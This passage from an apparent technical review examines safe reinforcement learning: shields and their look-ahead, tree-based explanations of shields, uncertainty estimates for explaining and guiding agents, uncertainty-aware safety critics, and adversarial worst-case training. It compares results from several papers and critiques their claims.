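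The benchmark also tested which action the agent should learn from after a replacement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends linking the reward to the action the drone carried out. This helped when the method picked the nearest safe action but lowered performance with random replacement. Keeping the agent's original choice and adding a penalty for each override worked best in both cases, and these agents outperformed the average for agents without a safety mechanism.

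### Effects on learning speed and return

Shields often speed up learning. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while another drone might try to hit it. The shielded and unshielded agents ended with similar rewards, but the shielded one learned in a fraction of the time and never crashed. Pranger and Könighofer found a larger gap in a similar game, where the unshielded agent never learned to avoid its pursuer.

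Rieder and colleagues trained agents on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, and averaged the results over five runs. The agent learned to reach the goal when it had a shield. Without one, it stayed near the start and did not learn the task, much like the agents Mani and colleagues trained on the island.

Shields can also slow learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO learned slightly more slowly with a shield in most of its environments and much more slowly in two bridge-crossing tasks. In those tasks the shortest path goes through danger, and the shielded agent had to find a longer route.

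The difference probably depends on whether the safety rule agrees with the reward. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that control a pump in a mine. The agents that had to switch the pump on when the water was high learned much faster than the others. Switching it on was also the best way to earn reward, so the rule gave them part of the solution. A rule that forbids the highest-reward route doesn't help the agent in this way.

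The threshold also affects the final return. In a windy city, a drone with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and got a higher return than one with no shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around a building and got a lower return.

Adding a shield only at deployment can also hurt performance, because the agent has never learned to work with it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such shields usually intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and may then force it into a safe but poor course of action.

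### How far ahead the shield looks

How many steps ahead the risk calculation looks can matter even more than the threshold. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) kept the threshold at 0.05 and varied the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps, with 100 training runs for each setting. In the crossroads task, the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed danger. Each road takes 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are more dangerous. The table gives the final policy's reward and the percentage of its episodes that were unsafe.

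| Look-ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% |
| 50 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

A shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no safer at the crossroads than one that looked 6 steps ahead, because neither stopped the agent from taking the dangerous road. In the gravity task, each increase in look-ahead made the agent safer but lowered its reward. Look-ahead had little effect on safety in the other three tasks. An explanation that an action is "safe" should therefore include the number of steps that claim covers.

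These shields also had to learn the model's probabilities during training. Brorholt and colleagues gave each probability a range and assumed the worst value in it, so the shield was strict where data was scarce. In the gravity task, a shield that knew the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield was about as safe but allowed a reward of only 8.27. Not knowing the model therefore reduced the reward by more than 11 points, in addition to the reduction caused by the safety rule.

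A strict shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of steps, including actions that the shield would have blocked. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that too little data may make it impossible to construct any shield that meets the safety target. The explanation "blocked because the risk is high" can mean either that the action is known to be dangerous or that the agent has rarely tried it, and the risk figure alone does not show which.

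### A wrapper that checks one step at a time

The library by Mishra and colleagues does not use a model. Its run-time wrapper checks each proposed action against the designer's constraints for the current state. The wrapper allows the action if it satisfies them all and otherwise picks the action with the smallest total violation.

This takes much less computation than computing a shield, but the wrapper doesn't look ahead. It may work for a speed limit, which the agent can break or keep at each step, but it would act too late to prevent some collisions. If a fast car is ten metres from a wall, perhaps no action would make it hit the wall on the next step. The wrapper would then allow every action, even if a crash were already unavoidable. Mishra and colleagues describe the wrapper as a run-time safety guarantee, but their agent often broke its speed limit early in training.

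The library's SHAP scores don't describe the wrapper, so when it replaces an action, the scores can't explain the replacement.

### Three trees that explain a shield

Rieder and colleagues set out to explain the shield itself. Their method needs the same model and safety rule as the shield, and it puts every state into one of four risk categories:

| Category | Actions within the threshold | What the shield allows |
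|---|---|---|
| Safe | All | Everything |
| Critical | Some | Only the actions within the threshold |
| Dangerous | None, but the agent has not yet broken the rule | Only the safest action |
| Unsafe | The agent has already broken the rule | Nothing |

With a threshold of 0.03, the drone next to the building is in a dangerous state, and the drone one cell further west is in a critical one.

The method then builds three decision trees, each answering a more specific question. The *state tree* covers the whole model and sorts states into the four categories. In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a car is four metres from an obstacle, and the tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.

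The *action tree* covers only the states that end at the same leaf of the state tree. For a critical state, it shows which actions are allowed and under what conditions. For example, the car must brake when the obstacle is less than five metres away, but at a greater distance it could also keep its speed. For a dangerous state, the tree shows which action is safest.

The *consequence tree* shows what a blocked action could lead to. The method assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and then always takes the safest action. It lists paths to a violation, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes the threshold. For example, if the car keeps its speed, it will be two metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking will then lead to a collision within two more steps.

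The state and action trees match the shield exactly, whereas a surrogate fitted to a neural network generally only approximates it. The trees can still misrepresent the environment. In the most complicated highway simulation, the shielded agent crashed a few times because the traffic model was not fully accurate, and trees built from that model would have contained the same errors.

### A blocked move on Frozen Lake

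In the Frozen Lake test, the agent moves in the intended direction 95% of the time and slips in another direction 5% of the time. The threshold is 0.075 and the look-ahead is unlimited. The designers gave the trees useful inputs, such as the distance to the nearest hole overall and in each direction.

At position (6, 7), the shield blocks the agent from moving north. The consequence tree shows a set of paths into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, which is above the threshold, so the move is too risky even if the agent is as careful as possible afterwards. A slip on the first step can account for at most 0.05, so the tree must include paths on which the agent slips later, and a person who looked only at the neighbouring squares would miss that part of the risk.

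The figure of 0.08 is only a lower bound on the risk, because the algorithm stops adding paths once it has enough evidence to justify the block. An operator who wants to know whether a threshold of 0.1 would allow the move needs the full risk from the shield's own calculation.

For dangerous states in the same grid, the action tree gives a short rule. The agent should move east if the nearest hole in that direction is far enough away, and otherwise move towards the nearest safe state.

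### How much smaller the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured each tree's size by its number of nodes, counting both questions and leaves. They compared their trees with the shield's lookup table and with a single tree that represents the whole shield. They ran the comparison on four highway simulations and two versions of a task in which an aircraft must stay near the centre line of a taxiway. Each shield has several action trees, so the results table gives their average size.

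| Case | Lookup table entries | Single tree | State tree | Average action tree | State and action trees together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
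| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

The paper compares the trees with the shield's lookup table when it claims they are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. Most of that reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree. In the largest case, this reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, a factor of more than 400, and splitting the tree reduces the size by about another factor of five. In three of the six cases, the state tree and an average action tree together are slightly larger than the single tree.

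Some trees are also much larger than the averages suggest. In the two-lane case with variable speed, one action tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. The average of 33 is little help to a driver who needs the large tree. The paper's appendix gives different sizes for the largest case (just under 70 nodes for the state tree and an average of 36 for the action trees), but the total is almost the same.

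Node counts may not be the best measure for someone who wants to understand one decision, because that person only has to follow one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. In a well-balanced tree with 555 nodes, each path would have about eight or nine questions, but Rieder and colleagues do not report path lengths. Someone who has to approve the whole shield would need the state tree and all the action trees, and the table does not give their combined size.

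### What the trees leave out

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability only by tree size and did not test the trees on people. The 57-node state tree has 29 leaves, and many of Narayanan and colleagues' participants struggled with trees of at most ten leaves. A professional operator with more training might do much better, but only a user study could show this.

The trees also depend on hand-designed quantities. In the largest highway case, much of the tree deals with special situations where the car can escape by changing lanes and braking. Rieder and colleagues say that adding a quantity for those situations would make the tree much smaller, but designing it requires detailed knowledge of the task. On Frozen Lake, the trees stayed small when about 4% of the squares were holes and grew when 20% were, because the dangerous areas then overlapped. The explanations do not reduce the agent's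 return, and each tree took less than 20 seconds to compute in the highway tests.

The biggest gap is that the trees explain only what the shield forbids. If it blocks north and east, they don't explain why the agent flew south instead of west. In a safe state, they show only that every action is allowed. Explaining the agent's preferences among the allowed actions requires another method, such as reward decomposition.

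### Explaining an agent after a formal safety check

An engineer can check a finished policy with a *model checker*, a program that calculates the probability that a system will satisfy a rule, instead of blocking the policy's actions. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this check to choose which states to explain. They follow the trained policy through every state it can reach, and the model checker calculates the exact probability. They then feed the states relevant to the rule into the policy's network and record how strongly each neuron responds.

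In a *co-activation graph*, each node is a neuron and each connection shows how closely two neurons' responses correlate across a set of states. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, gives high scores to neurons that correlate strongly with other high-scoring neurons. If a neuron receives an input, such as fuel level, its score indicates how important that input is.

Gross and Spieker tested the method on a taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. For completing two jobs, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. When they cut those inputs' connections, the probability of success fell from 1 to 0.25, which suggests the taxi was picking one of the four possible destinations at random. For completing one job, fuel level also ranked highly, and cutting the top inputs reduced the probability of success to zero.

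These tests show that the policy needed the inputs, but the researchers did not report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, and the taxi might have failed without those too. The graph for one job was also based on only 12 states, and it ranked part of the passenger's destination highly although the destination is the same on every first job. The method may help an engineer decide which inputs to test, but it doesn't explain a particular turn to a passenger.

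*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the model checker's input readable by building a CAPS graph of the policy. The method adds a risk estimate to each group of states and checks the graph against a safety rule. If the check fails, the model checker returns a path through the graph that a person can follow, for example from "near the start" into the danger zone. If it passes, the method searches for failures missing from the graph, starting from risky states and altering them to resemble situations that are rare in the data.

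The search was necessary because the graphs were poor copies of the policies. They preserved the policy's action in 83% of the groups of states in one navigation task, 51% in a maze and 37% in a simulated insulin-dosing task. The model checker found between 5 and 11 failures in each task, while the search flagged 94 in the maze and 86 in the navigation task.

Le and colleagues then added a shield that switched to a safer policy when estimated risk was high. The model checker no longer found any failures in the readable graph for either task, but the search still flagged 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task.

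However, the search records a failure whenever the learned risk estimate passes a threshold, even if no collision occurs. It also alters states, and some of the altered states may be unreachable in practice. Some of the 63 and 57 recorded failures could therefore be false alarms, and an engineer would have to replay each one in the simulator from a reachable state to find out.

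## Using the agent's own uncertainty

Estimates of uncertainty can show whether an action looks risky because it has often gone wrong or because the agent has hardly ever tried it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and can be reduced with more training, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and cannot. With estimates of both, a drone's explanation could be that it avoided an alley because it had rarely flown there, even though the alley may be safe.

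### Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty

One common method trains several critics, called an *ensemble*, from different random starting weights and on different samples of the agent's experience. Each critic predicts a distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles, instead of only the average. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe a way to split the variance of these predictions, which they take from a 2020 paper by Clements and colleagues:

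$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_{q}\big[\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\theta_{k,q}\big] \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{k}\,\theta_{k,q}\big]$$

Here θ_{k,q} is the return that critic k predicts at quantile q. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes after averaging the critics, and epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the critics' predictions.

Suppose a drone can follow a gusty river it has flown many times or take an alley it has never flown. Two critics each predict the return of a bad flight and of a good flight, which are equally likely.

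| Route | Critic A: bad, good | Critic B: bad, good | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 3, 17 | 5, 15 | 36 | 1 |
| Alley | 3, 5 | 15, 17 | 1 | 36 |

Both rows contain the same four numbers, so both routes have an average return of 10 and a total variance of 37. On the river, each critic predicts that returns vary a lot between flights. In the alley, each critic predicts a steady return, but the predicted value differs between critics.

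*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. It runs the network many times on the same input, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

These estimates are less reliable for an agent than for an ordinary classifier, because critics learn partly from their own predictions and the policy keeps changing. An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In the extreme case, critics that start with identical weights and learn in the same way never disagree, so their estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero however wrong they are. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues correct for this by adding the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target. But the target depends on the reward and the next state, so a drone can't compute this correction before it enters the alley.

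### What an agent does with the estimates

An agent that is still learning gains most from experience where epistemic uncertainty is high and aleatoric uncertainty is low. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use this to choose which stored experiences the agent should learn from again. They give each one the priority

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic}}{\text{aleatoric}}\right)$$

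where the epistemic part includes the distance to the target. Without that distance, the priority is about 1.8 for the alley and 0.01 for the river. Many agents instead replay the experiences with the largest prediction errors, but random outcomes go on producing errors after there is nothing left to learn. In a test with five options that had the same average reward and increasing noise, the error-based rule chose the noisiest option too often, while the new rule favoured stable ones. The new rule also had a higher median score across 57 Atari games, with three training runs per game.

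An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide how much to explore. The framework in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) accepts any measure of uncertainty and outperformed standard exploration strategies in several environments. When safety violations during training matter, the agent can limit this exploration to policies that meet its safety budget, as ActSafe does.

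Once an agent is in use, high epistemic uncertainty about an action is a reason to avoid it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) warns that safety filters built on learned world models can confidently classify a risky situation as safe if it is unlike the training data. A filter that accounts for the model's uncertainty could block the action that leads to such a situation.

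An agent can also hand the decision to a person. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) compares ensembles, dropout and networks that predict their own variance as ways to decide when an agent should ask for help. A remote pilot who knows the alley could resolve the drone's epistemic uncertainty about it. The pilot can't predict a gust over the river any better than the drone can, but might still decide whether the flight is worth the risk.

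The same estimate can therefore lead to opposite actions. A drone in training might enter the alley because it is unfamiliar, and a drone making deliveries might avoid it for the same reason. An explanation that mentions uncertainty also has to include the rule the agent uses to act on it.

### Does uncertainty make an agent easier to explain?

Uncertainty estimates add a reason that an ordinary critic can't provide, but they don't make the policy easier to read, and using ten critics instead of one makes the system larger. The reasons can also go out of date, since an alley that is unfamiliar in March may be familiar by June. Uncertainty, like a risk estimate, explains a choice only if it influenced that choice. An agent that always picks the highest average return would treat the river and the alley as equally good, so it would be false to say that it avoided the alley because of uncertainty.

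Peixoto and Azim (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Approach for Reinforcement Learning Systems*, made an early case for combining uncertainty with explanation. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a network that estimates the return of each action, and added uncertainty estimates with Bayesian deep learning. They compared it with four agents:

- a plain DQN;
- a double DQN, which corrects a tendency to overestimate returns;
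- a dueling double DQN, which also estimates the value of the state separately;
- a double DQN with prioritised replay.

They report that the uncertainty estimate made decisions more efficient and stable, which are measures of performance. To explain the agent, they suggest an interface that shows the environment, the agent's view of it, a heatmap of its input, the value of the state, and the estimated return of each action with its uncertainty. The interface might well help people, but comparing learning algorithms can't show that. A test would compare people who see the uncertainty display with people who see the same interface without it.

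Research on people gives reasons for caution about showing users an agent's uncertainty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an interface that shows how well an agent is likely to perform in the current state and in similar environments. It significantly increased users' trust, but that helps only if the agent deserves the trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews studies of AI advice in general. In one, people were more likely to accept recommendations with high confidence scores than those with low ones, as a designer would want. In another, hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question which displays of uncertainty non-experts can use, and suggests testing whether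 figures based on an agent's measured record work better than the agent's own statements of confidence.

### Which inputs make an agent more certain

Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, explain an agent's uncertainty by scoring how much each input contributes to the agent's certainty. They use Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the result, and averages that change over every possible order.

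This requires the agent's estimate for every subset of visible inputs, including subsets it would never meet in practice. The usual solution is to train a separate network on partly hidden inputs, but the scores then describe that network and not the agent. EXPOSURE uses one network for both acting and explaining, and hides random inputs during training. One part of the network turns the visible inputs into a *belief*, a probability distribution that reflects what the hidden ones might be. Another part uses the belief to predict the average and variance of the return, and a third fills in the hidden inputs. When the agent acts, it uses everything it can observe.

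For a set C of visible inputs o_C, an action a and a return G, the variance of the return splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(O,a) \mid o_C\big)}_{\text{observational}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid O,a) \mid o_C\big]}_{\text{inherent}}$$

O is the full observation and Q is the expected return. Observational uncertainty comes from hidden inputs and is zero when all inputs are visible, but inherent uncertainty remains.

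Suppose a drone's only input is its battery reading, and full and low batteries are equally common. With a full battery it expects a return of 16 with a variance of 2, and with a low battery it expects 4 with a variance of 10. If the reading is hidden, the observational uncertainty is the variance of 16 and 4, which is 36, and the inherent uncertainty is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. The reading gets a score for how much it reduces each uncertainty. A full reading reduces them to 0 and 2, so its scores are 36 and 4. A low reading also reduces the observational uncertainty to 0, but it raises the inherent uncertainty to 10, so its scores are 36 and −4. The second score is negative because the return is less predictable with a low battery.

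EXPOSURE also scores how much each input narrows the agent's belief about the hidden inputs. This score differs from observational uncertainty because two possible boards may lead to the same return. An input that rules out one of them makes the belief more certain without changing the expected return.

Farhadyar and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe and on 4-by-4 Minesweeper with three mines. These games are small enough to compute exact Shapley values, with 512 subsets of inputs in tic-tac-toe and 65,536 in Minesweeper. The table shows how well EXPOSURE's ranking of the inputs matched the exact ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The score of the better of two baselines is in brackets. Neither baseline can explain the belief. One uses a separate network for hidden inputs, and the other trains the agent on hidden inputs without a belief.

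| Game | Expected return | Inherent uncertainty | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 (0.66) | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | 0.67 (0.49) | 0.85 (0.65) | 0.56 |
| Minesweeper | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.82 (0.68) | 0.59 |

Observational uncertainty was harder to explain. In tic-tac-toe, the match was 0.64 against the random opponent and 0.42 against the strong one, compared with 0.53 and 0.23 for the better baseline. With a match of 0.42, many inputs are ranked in the wrong order. The explanations did not make the agent play worse. It performed about as well as the baselines in tic-tac-toe and won 75.5% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5% for a baseline and 87.9% for perfect play. Its network has about four times as many parameters as the baseline without a belief, but enlarging that baseline to a similar size did not close the accuracy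 gap.

The scores can be informative. On one tic-tac-toe board, the input that most reduced inherent uncertainty was a weak edge move by the opponent, which made the outcome easier to predict.

The exact values came from each agent's own estimates of return and variance, so a good match shows that the scores describe the agent correctly, though the agent may still be wrong about the game. Farhadyar and colleagues also point out that a correct ranking doesn't show that the size of the uncertainty is right. They did not test the explanations on people.

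The category names can mislead. In Minesweeper, uncertainty about the hidden mines counts as inherent because no visible input reveals them. Observational uncertainty arises only when the method hides something the agent normally sees. The researchers acknowledge that neither category is epistemic, because a perfectly trained agent would have both kinds of uncertainty. EXPOSURE could show that the wind reading makes the drone less certain over the river, but not that the drone has rarely flown in the alley.

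### Using uncertainty to reject explanations

Epistemic uncertainty may be more useful as a warning that an explanation could be unreliable than as an explanation itself. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose checking it before generating an explanation. If it is high, the system can skip the explanation or switch to a more thorough method.

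They tested the idea on classifiers, mostly with tabular data on wine, beans, rice and bacteria. In one test, they divided inputs into groups with low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty, added small amounts of noise, and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. Explanations were much less stable for the high-uncertainty group than for the other two in every dataset and at every noise level.

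They then pooled 5,000 cases with different amounts of noise, counted an explanation as stable if its ranking correlated at 0.7 or higher with the original, and skipped the most uncertain cases. The table shows the effect of skipping half of the cases. The unfiltered shares follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Dataset | Stable without the filter | Stable with the filter | Stable explanations that the filter keeps |
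|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The filter nearly eliminated unstable explanations for beans and rice, but it also discarded about two in five stable ones. It helped less with wine, where the quality labels are subjective and most of the uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine data, skipping the uncertain half lowered average stability slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725. The check takes little computation, needing 50 runs of the network with dropout compared with 5,000 runs for LIME.

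To test accuracy as well as stability, Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values. Predictions changed much more for inputs with low epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that SHAP had found features that mattered. But part of the difference may come from measuring changes in log-odds, a scale on which confident predictions start further from the midpoint and have more room to move. Replacing randomly chosen features as well would have shown how much.

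Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose an explanation. If epistemic uncertainty is high, their system rejects the explanation and reports the lack of training data instead. Otherwise, it gives a counterfactual (the nearest training example with a different label) if aleatoric uncertainty is high, and scores for each feature if it is low.

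They tested this on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. With an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty based on neighbouring examples, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals in all ten tabular datasets, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This is not very surprising, because that estimate is high where neighbours have different labels. With an ensemble, most of the correlations were weaker and two had the wrong sign. SHAP scores were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high, with some exceptions. The evidence for rejecting explanations is weaker, consisting mainly of rejection curves and examples such as an outlier whose explanation made little sense. Mikriukov and colleagues provide stronger evidence for rejecting explanations.

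### From classifiers to agents

Both papers studied supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Their results may carry over to agents, but this needs testing because uncertainty means something different for an agent.

A classifier has high aleatoric uncertainty when examples with different labels lie close together, so a small change to the input may change its answer. In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty is high when the agent's return is hard to predict, even if the best action is obvious. For example, if every route is gusty but one is much shorter, no small change to the state would make a drone choose another. Zhu and colleagues' rule for selecting counterfactuals would therefore need a different measure, such as the gap between the estimated returns of the best two actions.

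The uncertainty must also come from the network that the explanation describes. In a DQN, the same network estimates returns and determines the action. If an agent has a separate policy network, an ensemble of critics may have low uncertainty about a state in which the policy's behaviour is arbitrary.

Researchers could test the filter on an agent by sampling familiar and unfamiliar states, estimating epistemic uncertainty in each, and checking whether the explanations' fidelity and stability fall as uncertainty rises. A drone that avoids uncertainty will rarely visit the unfamiliar states, so the researchers would have to start some episodes there.

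Even a filter that works would withhold explanations in unfamiliar situations, which may be where accidents happen. An investigator would learn that the drone had little data, but not why it turned left.

### The price in computation and caution

An ensemble of critics takes more computation than a single critic, though the critics can share most of their layers. When Carrasco-Davis and colleagues timed training on the Atari game Pong, each step took about 12% longer with an ensemble on a GPU and about 60% longer on a CPU.

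*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes critics that deliberately overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores carefully. In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that this often inflates or flattens the cost estimates everywhere, so the policy gets little information about which direction is safer and stops improving.

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) adds caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. It calculates an epistemic uncertainty score u for each stored experience and uses log(1 + u) to weight the penalty that raises cost estimates. It doubles this weight if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, it also moves the cost estimates of the most uncertain experiences towards those of similar experiences that the critic is confident about.

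The table compares USC with an unconstrained agent, a standard safety critic and a conservative one. Each cell gives return and cost.

| Task | Unconstrained | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, easier | 6.57, 1.05 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| Car to goal, harder | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car to button, easier | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
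| Car to button, harder | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| Robot arm | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| Running robot | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The paper's main result is about 40% fewer violations with similar or higher reward. This matches the results on the two button tasks, where cost fell by 37% and 39% relative to the unconstrained agent and return rose slightly. In the two goal tasks, cost fell by less than 10%. The running robot had almost no violations but lost about a third of its return.

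USC's main advantage over the other safety critics is its higher return. In the easier button task, all three critics had similar costs, given how much the results varied, but USC had the highest return. In the harder one, the standard critic had a lower cost than USC but about a third of its return. Some of the return lost to safety in these tasks therefore came from caution in the wrong places, and using uncertainty better recovered it.

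*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) is pessimistic about what the agent has learned, rather than about the environment as in training against worst-case disturbances. An ordinary update calculates which change to the policy's weights would improve it. SHAPO first moves the weights to a nearby policy that performs worse, calculates the improvement there, and applies it to the original policy. The researchers show that, under simplifying assumptions, the worse policy is the most likely one in the pessimistic tail of the uncertainty about the weights.

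The effect is strongest for rare actions, where the agent learns faster from failures than from successes. In a simplified case using the researchers' illustrative setting, when the agent tries an action three standard deviations from its usual one, SHAPO's update is about 30% larger than an ordinary update if the result is bad and about 24% smaller if it is good.

The researchers added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and tested them on two navigation tasks and two walking robots, with five seeds each. SHAPO improved return, safety or both in every task, and it reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. Applying a similar adjustment only to the critic did not make exploration safer. SHAPO has to calculate a second gradient for each update. The researchers tuned its two extra settings but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed, which may have favoured it a little.

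Neither paper measured explanation quality, but Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates with the true hazards in the harder goal task. USC's error in how cost changes from place to place was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the standard critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. An explanation based on USC's estimates might therefore show more accurately where the danger lies. But both methods use uncertainty only during training, so "the car turned because it was uncertain" would not describe how either trained agent chooses its actions.

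## Explaining agents trained for the worst case

In worst-case training, an agent learns to do as well as possible under the worst disturbance in the designer's set, without needing to estimate how likely that disturbance is. This often makes the agent cautious, and an explanation method that assumes normal conditions can make the caution look like a mistake.

### Training against an adversary

Many algorithms set up worst-case training as a game between two policies. The agent tries to raise the return and an adversary tries to lower it. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. If the agent chooses a_P and the adversary chooses a_A, the environment receives a mixture of the two:

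$$m_\alpha(a_P, a_A) = (1-\alpha)\,a_P + \alpha\, a_A$$

The designer sets the adversary's strength, α, between 0 and 1. Suppose a drone's sideways thrust ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and α is 0.1. If the drone thrusts fully right and the adversary fully left, the actual thrust is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The designer doesn't have to list every wind speed or payload, because α stands in for all of them. But the method covers only disturbances that resemble a change in the action. Tessler and colleagues compare the mixture to a robot that is heavier than expected. They also study a version in which the adversary takes over completely with probability α. This is more like a sudden push.

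In the sudden-push version, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but with the mixture, the best policy may need to choose at random. Suppose a pole stands directly ahead of the drone, and full thrust to either side clears it by 1 metre in calm air. If the drone always goes right, the adversary always pushes left and the clearance is 0.8 metres. If the drone picks a side at random with equal probability, the adversary can't know which way to push, and the average clearance is 0.9 metres.

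### Why caution can look like a mistake

Suppose a drone trained this way can fly close to a building or take a wide path around it. The table shows the values for each part of the reward, in calm air and under the worst gust.

| Part of the reward | Close, calm | Wide, calm | Difference, calm | Close, gust | Wide, gust | Difference, gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | +30 |
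| Flight time | −10 | −12 | −2 | −11 | −13 | −2 |
| Total | −10 | −12 | −2 | −41 | −13 | +28 |

When the drone takes a wide route, reward decomposition using values that assume calm air shows only a disadvantage. There is then no minimal sufficient explanation, and an operator might conclude that the drone is faulty. With values that assume gusts, the explanation is that the wide route avoids a collision.

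The operator also needs to know α, because the designer's choice of α determines how strong a gust the drone prepares for. If such gusts never occur in that city, the drone's caution is unnecessary even though the explanation is accurate.

### The price in samples

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn from a simulator and must cope with any environment within a distance σ of it. They found that this robust training needs more data than standard training under some measures of distance but not others.

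With *total variation*, σ is the amount of probability that the adversary may move from some outcomes to others. A σ of 0.1 lets it raise the chance of the worst outcome by 10 percentage points. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the number of samples needed is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\;\varepsilon^2}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted loss of worst-case return. This is never more than ordinary learning needs. With γ at 0.99 and σ at 0.1, it is about a tenth as much. A likely reason is that when the worst outcome is always possible, the states differ less in value and there is less to learn.

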